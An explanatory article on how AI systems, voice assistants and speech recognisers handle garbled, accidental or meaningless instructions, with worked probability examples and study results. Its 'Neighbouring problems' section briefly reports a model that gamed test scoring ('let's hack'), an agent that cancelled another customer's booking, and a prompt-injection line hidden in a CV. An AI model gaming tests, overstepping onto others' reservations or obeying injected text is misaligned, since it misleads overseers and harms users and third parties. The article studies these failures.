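# Robustness of AI Systems to Malformed or Noisy Objectives

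## What counts as a malformed objective

Robustness to malformed or noisy objectives is an AI system's capacity to behave acceptably when its specification is defective. A specification is whatever a person gives a system to tell it what to achieve, such as a typed sentence, a spoken command, a logical formula or a scoring rule for training. Specifications can go wrong in ordinary ways, without an attacker, as when somebody misplaces a decimal point, a microphone drops a syllable, or a voice on the television says the name of the household's voice assistant.

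Definitions of robustness differ on what a system should do with a malformed objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes robust systems as those that "continue to behave as intended". A home assistant that ignores every unclear sentence will usually be safe, but it does not do what anybody intended. "As intended" also becomes hard to apply when a person's words differ from what the person wanted. The intended objective is what the person wanted, whether or not the specification says it. A specification is malformed when garbling, accident, contradiction or a slip keeps it from expressing that objective.

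### Models, agents and reward functions

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. It predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of a word, from the text so far, including the prompt, which is the text a user supplies. Unlike a compiler, which rejects a program with a missing bracket, next-token prediction does not check whether its input is well formed, so the model produces some continuation whatever the prompt contains. For example, people have typed random characters and received games in response.

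An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as editing files, sending messages or changing a boiler's setting. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model joined to a harness. The model interprets the available information and proposes actions, and the harness is the software that assembles the model's context and runs the loop of tool calls. A misunderstanding by an agent can do more damage than a chatbot's useless reply, because the agent may have deleted something by the time anyone notices.

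A reward function is a rule that gives a number to outcomes or behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones, so that the model comes to produce whatever scores highly. For a heating controller that should hold a bedroom at 16 degrees overnight, the function might be

r = −|T − 16|

where T is the bedroom temperature. The best possible score is zero, and every degree of error costs a point. Nobody says this formula aloud to a machine, but it is a specification like any other and can contain a typing error. With 61 in place of 16 the controller learns to roast the sleeper, and without the minus sign it learns to stay as far from 16 as it can.

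### From wish to action

A person's wish becomes a machine's action in five steps: intention, expression, transmission, parsing and pursuit. Suppose someone tells a voice assistant, "Turn the heating down to sixteen at night."

An objective can go wrong first in the intention behind it. Suppose someone sleeps badly in a stuffy bedroom and decides to keep the house cooler at night. If the room is hot because a neighbour's boiler pipe runs behind the wall, a lower thermostat setting chills the rest of the house and leaves the sleeper as hot as before. The result is then no good even if every later step works perfectly.

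When putting an intention into words, a person may say the wrong number, such as "twenty-six", or the wrong word, such as "lights" for "heating". Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly a thousand recorded errors and noted that speakers frequently replace a word with one related in meaning, such as "door" for "window".

The words must then reach the machine, a step called transmission. A noisy dishwasher can drown out the end of "sixteen" so that the machine receives "six", a setting that many thermostats allow.

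The parser is the part of the system, programmed or learned, that turns raw input into a command or objective. It might take "night" to begin at six in the evening, when the family is still at dinner. Parsers also differ from one another more than their users probably suspect. *Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) lists how ten programs and devices handled the malformed number 1.2.3. All ten accepted it in some form, but their results varied. A handheld calculator read it as 1.23, one hospital infusion pump as 1.3, and another as 1.2. The search engine Wolfram Alpha multiplied the digits to get 6, and a spreadsheet produced a date.

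Pursuit is how the system acts on the command it has extracted. An ordinary thermostat switches off the boiler and waits for the room to cool. An agent that also controls motorised windows could reach sixteen degrees much sooner by opening them in January, which satisfies the instruction as worded but wastes heat the person has paid for.

An error at one step in transmitting an objective looks like ordinary input to the next step. If the noise of a dishwasher drowns out the end of a spoken number and only "six" gets through, nothing in that word shows that part of it is missing. The system has no access to the original intention, so it has to infer it from what it receives.

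### Four kinds of defect

A garbled specification is one that was damaged in transmission. The damage is obvious in "Turn the h… down to six…", but not in "Turn the heating down to six" if the speaker said "sixteen".

An accidental input is one that nobody meant as an instruction. The person remarks to a guest, "We turn the heating down to sixteen at night," and the assistant turns the heating down. This is a false activation, in which the system acts on words that nobody addressed to it. Typed text can also be mistaken for a command. Norman describes an experimental text editor with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. A writer who tried to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while the program was in command mode deleted the entire manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion.

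Partly meaningless specifications mix a sound request with nonsense, as in "Turn the heating down to sixteen at night and flannel the Tuesday." The designer has to decide whether the nonsense makes the rest unreliable. Spreadsheets tend to calculate as if it does not. Thimbleby and Cairns show that Microsoft Excel still totals a column of good numbers when one entry is typed as "3.1." It treats the faulty entry as text, counts it as zero and gives no warning.

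A specification can also be well-formed but wrong, when a slip produces a different valid command, meaning one that the parser accepts and the system can act on. For example, "Turn the heating up to twenty-six at night" is grammatical and executable even if the person meant to say something else. Such slips can have serious consequences. Thimbleby and Cairns quote a report on an infusion pump that somebody had accidentally programmed to deliver 68 millilitres an hour instead of the 6.8 ordered, and the patient died the next day.

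The pump case also shows that the kinds can be hard to tell apart. An investigation found that the decimal key needed more force than the digit keys, and that a user could easily believe the press had registered when it had not. The error was a slip if the nurse left out the decimal point, but the number was garbled during entry if the nurse pressed the key and the machine missed it. Many medical devices log the resulting number, not the keys pressed, so a log may not show which happened. The four kinds classify errors by origin, but the receiving system often has only the number.

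### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists had named these errors well before voice assistants existed. Norman defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In 1990, James Reason, who studied error in aviation and other hazardous industries, distinguished slips from mistakes. His definitions, quoted in the University of New Mexico's course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, describe slips and lapses as failures in executing or storing a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan behind it was good, and mistakes as failures of judgement.

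Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* separates the cases with three questions. The first is whether the person intended to act at all. The remark to the guest was never an instruction, so it was not an error in giving one. The second is whether the actions went as planned. Somebody who says "twenty-six" for "sixteen" has made a slip. The third is whether actions that went as planned achieved the desired outcome. If they didn't, the plan was probably at fault, as with the pipe behind the bedroom wall, and the person has made a mistake.

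For anyone designing a system that takes instructions, slips and mistakes differ in how easily a listener can catch them. One of Reason's examples of a slip is a doctor who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A pharmacist who knows the drug can see that the doctor would be unlikely to order that dose, and can call to correct it. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake. Asking that doctor to confirm the prescription wouldn't reveal the error, because the doctor intended the dose as written. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of one of Reason's later books, quotes his view that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips, can go unnoticed for long periods, and can remain a matter of debate even after somebody has found them. Similarly, a voice assistant can query a request for twenty-six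 degrees, but it has no way to know about the neighbour's pipe.

Slips can be hard to catch because the wrong sentence may be as grammatical and meaningful as the right one, as when Norman said "reputation" for "representation" while leading a conference discussion. Speakers may also fail to notice their own slips. Norman describes a van driver who asked a passenger to adjust the window, meaning the mirror, and repeated the request through several rounds of confusion. He explains that the driver's mental check on speech could confirm that the word came out properly, but not that it was the right word. The passenger could tell that something was wrong, which is encouraging for machines that listen, but could not work out what it was.

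Capture errors, in which a familiar habit displaces the intended action, are probably harder for a machine to detect. Norman gives the example of setting out for the fish store, following the usual route and arriving home without any fish. Similarly, a person who says "twenty" to the thermostat every morning may say "twenty" on the one evening they meant to say "sixteen". The slip fits that person's past instructions better than the intended instruction would have. Norman's collection cannot show how common these errors are, and Norman declined to give percentages, because observers are selective in what they record.

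### Neighbouring problems

*LHAW* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, distinguishes underspecified requests, which lack information the task requires, from ambiguous ones, which have several valid readings that can each lead to a complete answer. Huang and colleagues use "underspecified" more broadly, for goals, context or constraints that are vague or missing. They ran agents on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six incomplete ones. When constraints were vague or missing, the agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but their compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points. In principle, underspecified requests differ from malformed ones because they may be exactly what the person chose to say. "Turn down to sixteen at night" is a borderline case. It is underspecified if the speaker left out the noun and garbled if a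 slamming door covered it, but the parser may receive much the same sound either way.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) defines reward hacking, also called specification gaming, as an agent meeting the operational test of success while violating the intent behind it. This may happen even when the specification is worded exactly as its author intended. Singapore AISI cites a model that looked for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. The tests were not garbled, but passing them was a proxy objective, which the model pursued instead of the intended one. Relying on them was closer to a mistake than to a slip. A harder case to classify is a gym-booking agent that pursued a higher position on a waitlist by cancelling another customer's reservation. *AI Safety* (2026) classifies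 this as specification gaming, but the request could equally be called underspecified, because few people who want a better place in a queue think to add that nobody else should lose theirs.

In goal misgeneralisation, the fault lies in what the system learned. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe systems whose abilities carry over to a new situation while their goal does not, even though the training specification was correct. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers substituted an "anti-expert" that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected negative reward. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that trained on a development server and may behave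 differently on a production system with live user data.

Malformed objectives are harder to distinguish from misgeneralisation when examples serve as the instruction. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values for the model to ask about. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues count this as misgeneralisation. But the examples were also part of the task specification, and none of them showed that the model could answer without asking, so the specification itself looks incomplete.

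Prompt injection requires an attacker, who exploits the way developers combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no boundary between the two. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in a CV that tells the screening system to approve it, and the model may follow the line as though the recruiter had written it. The same missing boundary can also lead a model to treat accidental input as an instruction. If the household assistant reads the owner's email and finds a friend's advice to turn the heating down to sixteen at night, it may change the setting. The friend intended no attack, so a filter designed to catch hostile text should let the advice through.

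## How noise can pass for a valid command

Accidental input can do harm only if it parses as a valid command, and the chance of that depends on the fraction of possible inputs that are valid commands. Suppose a terminal accepts three-letter commands, and its designers have given a meaning to 500 of the 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 possible strings. If random keystrokes enter 1,000 of these strings, about 28 will be commands, because 500 is 2.8% of 17,576. If all 17,576 strings had a meaning, the terminal would carry out all 1,000 without showing an error message.

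### Check letters

The designers can make the terminal safer without giving up any commands by adding a fourth letter that depends on the other three. For example, they could number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, add up the three letters of the command, divide by 26 and write the remainder as a letter. For HOT the sum is 7 + 14 + 19 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 14, so the check letter is O and the user types HOTO. Only 500 of the 456,976 possible strings are now valid, so the terminal accepts about one of the cat's 1,000 strings. With a second check letter it would accept roughly one random string in 24,000, but each check letter adds a keystroke to every command.

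Engineers call such a scheme an error-detecting code. It adds symbols that carry no new information, so that most damaged messages break a rule. The check letter also protects against typing slips. In the three-letter scheme, 75 other strings differ from each command by one letter, and if the 500 commands are chosen at random, about two of those strings are also commands. A user who hits one wrong key could then delete a file instead of printing it. With the check letter, changing any single letter makes the sum wrong, so one wrong key can't turn a command into another.

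The check misses some errors. Swapping two of the first three letters leaves the sum unchanged, so OHTO passes if OHT is also a command. A check also can't catch errors made before it was calculated. Computers routinely attach checks to the data they send one another, but if someone mistypes a thermostat setting as 61, the computer calculates the check from 61 and the controller receives that number intact.

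### Real noise is not random

The cat was a convenient assumption, because it produced every string equally often. Real noise produces some strings far more often than others, as British telephone engineers had to consider when they chose an emergency number in the 1930s. According to BT's *The 999 service is 80 years old today* (2017), they preferred 999 to 111 because wires moving together in the wind could transmit the equivalent of a 111 call. A dial telephone sent each digit as a series of pulses, one for a 1 and nine for a 9, so three knocks of the wires could pass for 111, while 999 took three runs of nine. Each is one number among a thousand three-digit numbers, so density alone would not separate them. (The engineers had another reason too: they could cheaply modify coin boxes to let callers dial 9 without paying.)

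The repetition that protected 999 against the wind is a weakness on mobile phones, because something pressing on one key in a pocket can easily dial the number. BT recorded a large increase in emergency calls in 2001, about half of them from mobiles and many of those accidental. A code that suits one source of noise may therefore need review when people start using different equipment.

### Why language has no check letter

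Human language has redundancy, so readers can usually restore a missing letter, and random letters seldom spell a word. But sentences have no checksum to reveal errors, and no rule makes sentences with different consequences look or sound different. "Six", "sixteen" and "sixty" sound alike and are all ordinary numbers. Errors in typed numbers are even harder to detect, since almost any string of digits is a number. Thimbleby and Cairns describe an infusion pump that received 68, also a valid number, instead of 6.8.

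Designers often further increase the share of possible inputs that count as valid commands, because people expect an assistant to understand phrases like "make it cooler" or "turn it down a bit". A parser that accepts these phrases accepts many more inputs than one that requires a fixed formula, and some of those inputs also come up in dinner conversation. Every contact, song and room that a household names adds more valid commands.

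Longer commands can still provide some of the protection of a check letter. In March 2018, owners of Amazon's Echo speakers reported that Alexa, the voice assistant, was laughing for no apparent reason. Amazon told Fortune (2018) that in rare circumstances the device could mistakenly hear the phrase "Alexa, laugh". The company disabled that phrase and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which it considered less likely to produce false positives. It also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing, so that people in the room would know why. A stray sound has to match more words to trigger the longer command, but the extra words give no guarantee because no rule ties them to the rest of the command.

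### The base rate

Density determines how much noise passes for a valid command. Estimating the probability that someone intended a particular activation also requires the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are intended instructions.

Suppose a microphone picks up one intended command in every 10,000 sounds, and the assistant wrongly accepts 0.01% of the rest. Out of 10,000 sounds, it correctly accepts the one command. It also accepts 0.01% of the other 9,999, which is almost exactly one. Half of its activations are therefore accidental, even though it handles 99.99% of all sounds correctly. In general,

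share of activations that are intended = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the base rate, h is the share of real commands that the assistant accepts, and f is the share of other sounds that it accepts by mistake. In the example p and f are both 0.0001 and h is 1, which gives one half.

In another home, where the family gives one command per 100,000 sounds, perhaps because the television is on all day, only about 9% of the same device's activations are intended. Reducing f tenfold in the original home would raise the intended share from 50% to 91%, but this usually lowers h too, because a stricter detector misses more real commands.

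The same arithmetic applies to emergency calls. A phone in a pocket rarely dials 999 in any given minute, but there are so many phones that accidental calls are common. In the service's first week in 1937, when callers had to turn a dial, 1,073 of 1,336 calls (80%) were genuine. By 2017, according to BT, about 35% of some 30 million calls a year involved no request for help, and most of those came from children playing with phones or people dialling by accident. In 2012 the BBC's *Dial 999* reported that half of all calls the previous year were unintended or pranks, and went no further than the human operator who screens calls before a fire engine is sent.

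### The Echo that sent a recording

In May 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a family's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. The recipient, a Seattle-based employee of the husband, phoned and told them to unplug their devices. The conversation was about hardwood floors, according to Hessler (2018), in *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation*. The family also used Amazon's devices to control heat, lights and security throughout the house.

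*Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation* (Pullen, 2018) reprints Amazon's full explanation, which describes four misunderstandings. The Echo woke because a word in the background conversation sounded like "Alexa". It then interpreted what followed as a request to send a message and asked aloud, "To whom?" It matched more of the conversation to a name in the customer's contact list. It then spoke the name, asked, "right?", and interpreted something in the background as "right".

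Amazon called this string of events unlikely, but the four misunderstandings were not independent, so multiplying their probabilities probably understates the chance of all four. If each had one chance in a thousand, multiplying would give one in a trillion. But the same microphone picked up the same people in the same room, and the same company's software interpreted them. Once the Echo had woken by mistake, it treated the rest of the conversation as addressed to it. Whatever made the first error possible, such as distance, overlapping voices or a television, was probably still there a few seconds later.

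Each step was also easier to pass by accident than the one before. A wake word, which switches the assistant on, is supposed to be rare in conversation, but a contact list offers many names to match. The last safeguard before a private recording left the house was the word "right," which English speakers use in almost any discussion, so it was the easiest for background talk to satisfy.

Asking aloud helps only if somebody notices the question. Hessler writes that the pair kept talking while the device spoke. A person who believes the assistant is asleep has no reason to answer it or to stop saying "right". The confirmation could work only if the people in the room knew they were talking with the machine, which is what it needed to check.

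A confirmation would have been much harder to pass by accident if it had used another channel, such as a tap on a phone. Similarly, when a caller makes no sound, British emergency operators may transfer the call to an automated system that asks the caller to press 55. Background talk cannot press a key, and a phone that dialled 999 by accident in a pocket would also have to enter 55 by accident at the right moment. The extra step is a nuisance to people who meant the command, so it makes sense mainly where a false confirmation could do serious harm.

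Small probabilities also add up over many devices. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla et al., 2020) cites Amazon's 2019 figure of more than 100 million devices sold with Alexa. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance per day of going through such a sequence, it would happen somewhere about every ten days. Amazon could therefore be right that the event was very unlikely for any one family and still have to expect more such events.

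### Accidental triggers on 11 smart speakers

The Portland sequence began with a mistaken wake word, and Schönherr and colleagues measured how often that happens. They placed 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each device's activity light. They then played 24-hour samples of television series, news broadcasts and speech recordings twice each. Whenever a light came on, they replayed a ten-second extract ten times to confirm the trigger. Two reviewers checked each confirmed case and discarded it if the audio contained the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

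The following counts come from 13 samples of English audio totaling 13 days. The right-hand column shows how many times the real wake word occurred.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Wake word actually said |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 0 |
| Alexa | 100 | 6 |
| Computer | 80 | 43 |
| Amazon | 67 | 67 |
| Echo | 43 | 9 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 2 |

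"Alexa" had about one distinct trigger for every three hours of material. Most confusions were with similar sounds, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". In the same year, Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television to smart speakers, and Schönherr and colleagues say the two studies' results agree.

The left-hand column understates the problem for a household. If a newsreader says "Amazon", meaning the company or the rainforest, and the device wakes, that is also a false activation, because nobody was speaking to it. A better detector of the sound "Amazon" would not help, because the newsreader did say the word.

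A wake word is a code with a single valid entry, so its safety depends on how many ordinary words lie close to it. To measure closeness, Schönherr and colleagues wrote each word as a sequence of phones, the smallest units of speech sound, and calculated

distance = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of phones that one must substitute, delete and insert to turn one word into the other, N is the total number of phones, and s, d and i are weights. They had synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers and chose the weights that best predicted which words would trigger them. In a refined version, which also gave each phone its own costs, an inserted phone counted for about a sixth as much as a substituted one. The detectors evidently tolerated extra sounds much better than wrong ones. Of the 100 words closest to "Computer", 32 woke the speaker. For "Alexa" the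 figure was 24, and for "Amazon" it was 7.

These numbers help explain why a wake word's length alone is a poor guide to how often it triggers by accident. In the reading test, "Hey Cortana" had fewer accidental triggers than "Cortana", 38 against 45, which fits the idea of a check letter. But the much shorter "Echo" had only 23. Schönherr and colleagues conclude that the average distance to common words matters as well as the number of words, and they recommend two-word wake words because saying the extra word takes almost no effort. The phrases that sound like a wake word also vary by language. In German, "Am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, resembles "Amazon", and the Mandarin for "big brother" resembles "Echo".

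Other people's conversation is the main cause of false triggers in wake-word detectors. About six hours of environmental noise without speech or music triggered none of the smart speakers. In the television material, every trigger was speech except a ringing phone, which set off "Amazon", and a car horn, which set off "Alexa".

#### The second check

Manufacturers already had a second check for the wake word. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took apart gave each sound a score between 0 and 1 and woke above 0.57, or above 0.43 while playing music or in a call. In 2017, a year before the Portland incident, Amazon had added a second, more powerful recogniser on its servers. After the speaker wakes, it sends the audio to this recogniser, which checks for the wake word again and stops the recording if it finds none.

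The server-side programs also accepted about half of the accidental triggers, depending on the wake word. They would have accepted hardly any if their errors were unrelated to those of the detectors on the devices. The overlap is what one would expect if the same sounds cause errors in both. Microsoft's program was an exception and accepted only 8 of 197 Cortana triggers, perhaps because a lax detector on the device had sent it many easy cases. Processing the same audio again does not help much either. On the Amazon and Google speakers, about three quarters of the triggers worked in at least four of ten replays.

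#### Changes since 2020

The counts describe devices and software from 2019 and 2020, and manufacturers have updated both many times since. In April 2020 Google added a setting that lets owners adjust how readily the speaker responds, so each household can choose its own balance between missed commands and false activations. In June 2026 Google announced that its Gemini for Home assistant had become better at filtering out accidental wake words, according to *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026). The assistant also ignores background speech better during Continued Conversation, a mode that lets the user ask a follow-up question without repeating the wake word. Without that rare word to separate commands from other talk, the assistant has to recognise in some other way that a sentence is meant for it.

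McNeal gives no rates, so it is hard to say how much has improved since the 2020 tests, but the problem has not gone away. In December 2026, *Stop accidentally triggering Siri by changing these accessibility settings* (James, 2026) still advised Apple users on how to keep the assistant from activating too often.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

After an assistant wakes, a speech recogniser turns the sound into words. One widely used recogniser is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Its encoder converts the audio into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers and the text so far to write one token at a time. The decoder is in effect a language model guided by audio. When the audio contains little evidence of speech, the decoder relies on what it has learned about how text usually looks and writes something plausible.

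Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper's large-v3 version on 301,317 recordings without speech. They took most of these from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips, excluding any tagged as speech, singing or music. The rest were other sound effects, artificial noise and silence. The correct transcript was always empty, but Whisper produced letters or numbers for 121,378 of the recordings (40.3%).

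That percentage is for one collection of sounds, with the language set to English and the randomness in Whisper's output turned off. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 21% to 76% for the same version on three other sets of sounds. The percentage also depends on whether punctuation alone counts as output. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that, on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background hum of an empty room, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% but wrote something, if only a full stop, for all of them.

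The text Whisper invents has little to do with the sound it receives. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of the inventions that Barański and colleagues collected, and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others credited subtitles to an online community. The researchers attribute these phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data, where they presumably often accompanied music or silence at the end of a clip. When the researchers cut or repeated 200 sounds to different lengths, Whisper invented text for 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second ones, and the same sound often produced different words.

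The wake-word detectors ignored hours of noise because they only had to decide whether the wake word was present, and the correct answer is nearly always no. Whisper can also reject noise. It estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech and discards the text if that probability is high enough. But the same decoder produces both the estimate and the text, so the check shares a source of error with what it checks, as the Echo's spoken confirmation did.

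### Fixes and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to use a separate program to detect speech and remove everything else before the audio reaches Whisper. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech with noises added before or after it. Whisper alone produced detectable inventions in 21.3% of the files. Adding a voice detector called Silero reduced that to 0.2%, while a weaker detector reduced it only to 12.5%.

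Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead altered Whisper's internal calculations while it was running, without retraining it. They took non-speech clips for which Whisper had invented text and others for which it had correctly written nothing, and compared the decoder's internal states, which are long lists of numbers. From the differences they extracted the few directions that best separated the two groups. During transcription they removed the part of each state that lay along those directions:

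h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the original state, B holds the directions, and α sets how much to remove. The change raises Whisper's estimated probability that a clip contains no speech, so its built-in rule discards more invented text. The rate of invented text, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sets of sounds, fell from 31.31% to 2.44%.

That version also discarded real speech, including more than a tenth of the test recordings with large-v3. A gentler version applies the correction only when Whisper already gives some probability to there being no speech. It cut the average rate of invented text from 31.31% to 3.74%, but rejected 1.4% to 2.9% of real speech with large-v3 and up to 10% with the medium-sized model. With large-v3, the gentler version and a separate voice detector had similar rates of invented text, at 4.09% and 5.24%, but the detector rejected no real speech. On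 these numbers, the detector looks like the better choice wherever a system has room for one, probably because its errors differ from Whisper's.

Zolkepli argues for changing the model itself, because some of the software that companies use to run it leaves out Whisper's built-in thresholds. Further training on silent clips with empty transcripts makes a model write less, but it can do so even when there is speech. One Malaysian version trained this way wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3. It also deleted 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word.

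Zolkepli therefore collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent, had synthetic voices say them, and trained the model on those recordings together with the silent ones. The training examples thus covered both when to transcribe "thank you for watching" and when to leave it out. Across 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in these spoken phrases, adding them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. The best model reduced the number of room-tone clips with invented words from 26 of 42 (61.9%) to one (2.4%) and raised recovery of real phrases to 82.7%.

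On real recordings without voices, the same model still wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9% before the training. Zolkepli had gathered the recordings largely by keeping clips in which a voice detector found no speech but large-v3 wrote words, so the starting rate was bound to be near 100%. The fall is real, but neither figure measures how often Whisper invents text in ordinary use. The training also made the model worse in other languages, raising the average character error rate across 58 languages from 0.305 to 0.398.

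### Why an invented sentence is worse than an error message

A program can handle an error message differently from a transcript. If the recogniser reports that it found no speech, a home assistant can stay idle or ask the person to repeat. If the recogniser instead turns a clip that is nearly all noise into "thank you", the next program receives a grammatical English phrase where it expects one, with no sign of the noise. As Zolkepli writes, "nothing downstream can tell the difference."

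Checking a transcript's wording is of limited help because the most common inventions are also common speech. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of typical inventions to delete from transcripts, but had to leave out "thank you" and "so" because people really say them. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a similar list from one set of sounds, it lowered the rate of invented text only from 44.25% to 38.75% on new clips from that set, and from 76.08% to 75.41% on a collection of city noises. In the real recordings that Zolkepli gathered, about half of what large-v3 wrote for clips without speech exactly matched a list of 40,891 known inventions, but so did roughly a fifth of its output for clips with speech, so a match is good evidence of an invention only if one already knows that nobody was speaking.

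Longer inventions can do more damage because they read like something the speaker really said. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from recordings collected for research on aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, so they were most likely to affect the people who had the most trouble speaking.

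Very short inventions may be the greater worry for a system that takes commands. In tests by Barański and colleagues, "okay" accounted for 0.94% of the inventions, or about 1,100 recordings of things like engines and animals. An assistant that had just asked whether to send a message could treat that "okay" as consent. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments and flagging them for another transcription or human review. The flag would at least show the next program that the "okay" might be noise.

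## Meaningless text given to language models

A terminal rejects most random text because few strings are valid commands. A language model lacks this protection because it continues whatever text it receives. It can answer nonsense with a question, a guess or thousands of words of rambling, depending on how its developers trained it and what else the prompt contains.

### A dog's keystrokes

*I Taught My Dog to Vibe Code Games* (Caleb Leak, 2026) describes how a small dog named Momo came to write prompts for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In December 2025, Momo stole a lip balm from behind a keyboard and left strange text in the terminal. A few weeks later, Meta eliminated Leak's job as a research engineer, and Leak began submitting such text on purpose. When given the string y7u8888888ftrg34BC, Claude Code replied that it looked like accidental keyboard input and offered to help.

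Leak then wrote a prompt to go before the keystrokes, posing as an eccentric game designer whose typed nonsense was "secret cryptic commands full of genius game ideas", and ordered Claude to interpret any input, however odd, as a meaningful instruction for a video game.

After that introduction, Claude Code produced a design from the same 18 characters. It read "y7u" as "you" because the keys are neighbours, interpreted the seven 8s as a long tongue, and unscrambled "ftrg" into "frog", although "ftrg" has no O. It explained the extra T as the sound of the tongue. It interpreted "34" as three dimensions and four directions, and "BC" as Bug Catcher. It proposed a 3D game called Swamp Snacker, in which the player is a frog catching insects.

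Leak later automated the process. Momo typed on a Bluetooth keyboard, and a program filtered out keys such as Escape, submitted the text once she had entered at least 16 characters, and triggered a pet feeder. A playable game usually followed within one to two hours. The games included a salad-building contest, a rhythm game about a drumming octopus, and a sheep-herding game that nobody could win because the first two sheep blocked the entrance to the pen.

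### Why one string can justify two replies

The formula for the share of a smart speaker's activations that are intended is a case of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence. It also applies to a random-looking string. Here p is the probability, before one reads its characters, that the user meant something by the string, h is the probability that someone with a message would type it, and f is the probability that an accident would produce it.

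Suppose that 1% of random-looking strings sent without any introduction are real messages, such as part numbers. Seven 8s in a row look like a paw resting on a key, so suppose also that an accident is ten times as likely as a message to produce this string. The probability that the string means something is then about 0.1%, and the right reply is a short question. If the user has credibly explained that such strings are nearly always commands, the 1% might instead be 99%. With the same tenfold ratio, the probability that the string means something is then 91%.

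Leak's prompt went further and ruled out accidents. That sets p to 1, so the formula gives 1 for every string. No keystrokes could have counted as evidence of an accident, even when a dog had typed them.

For a smart speaker, p depends on how often a household talks to it, but a user can change a language model's estimate of p by writing a sentence. Here the sentence was false, and Claude Code could not check it.

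Bayes' rule describes how a reader who believed the prompt should have changed their mind. The model may have done something different, because the prompt was also an instruction. It could have still rated the string as nonsense and invented a meaning only because the user had asked for one, which would also explain the frog.

### What the demonstration can show

The two replies show that this system could treat a string as an accident and, after a different introduction, as a design brief, but not how often it does either. Leak printed one reply of each kind, revised the prompt many times, and showed only a small sample of the games.

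The games are also not evidence that the keystrokes had much influence on them. Testing this would require submitting the same string many times, then many different strings, and comparing the results. If games from different strings differed no more than games from a single string, the specific characters would not have mattered. Leak ran no such test, but was surprised by "how little of the final result depended on Momo typing anything meaningful". For a while, every game had glowing neon shapes because of a file of notes that Claude Code keeps between sessions. When Leak wiped the file before each game, the results became much more varied.

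The games improved most when Leak gave Claude Code tools to take screenshots and play what it had built. Claude Code once played through all six stages of a game to check that the final fight worked. Such tests can find a broken health bar, but they can't show that nobody asked for the game, so a polished result is no evidence that anyone intended it.

### Identifying nonsense without stopping

Claude Code's first reply was short and sensible. Some models correctly identify gibberish but then fail to stop writing. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sent short strings of characters from mixed scripts to ten models with downloadable weights and two commercial ones. They estimated how often the output reached 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 words of English. The strings in this comparison all came from the same random process.

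| Model | Outputs of 20,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% |
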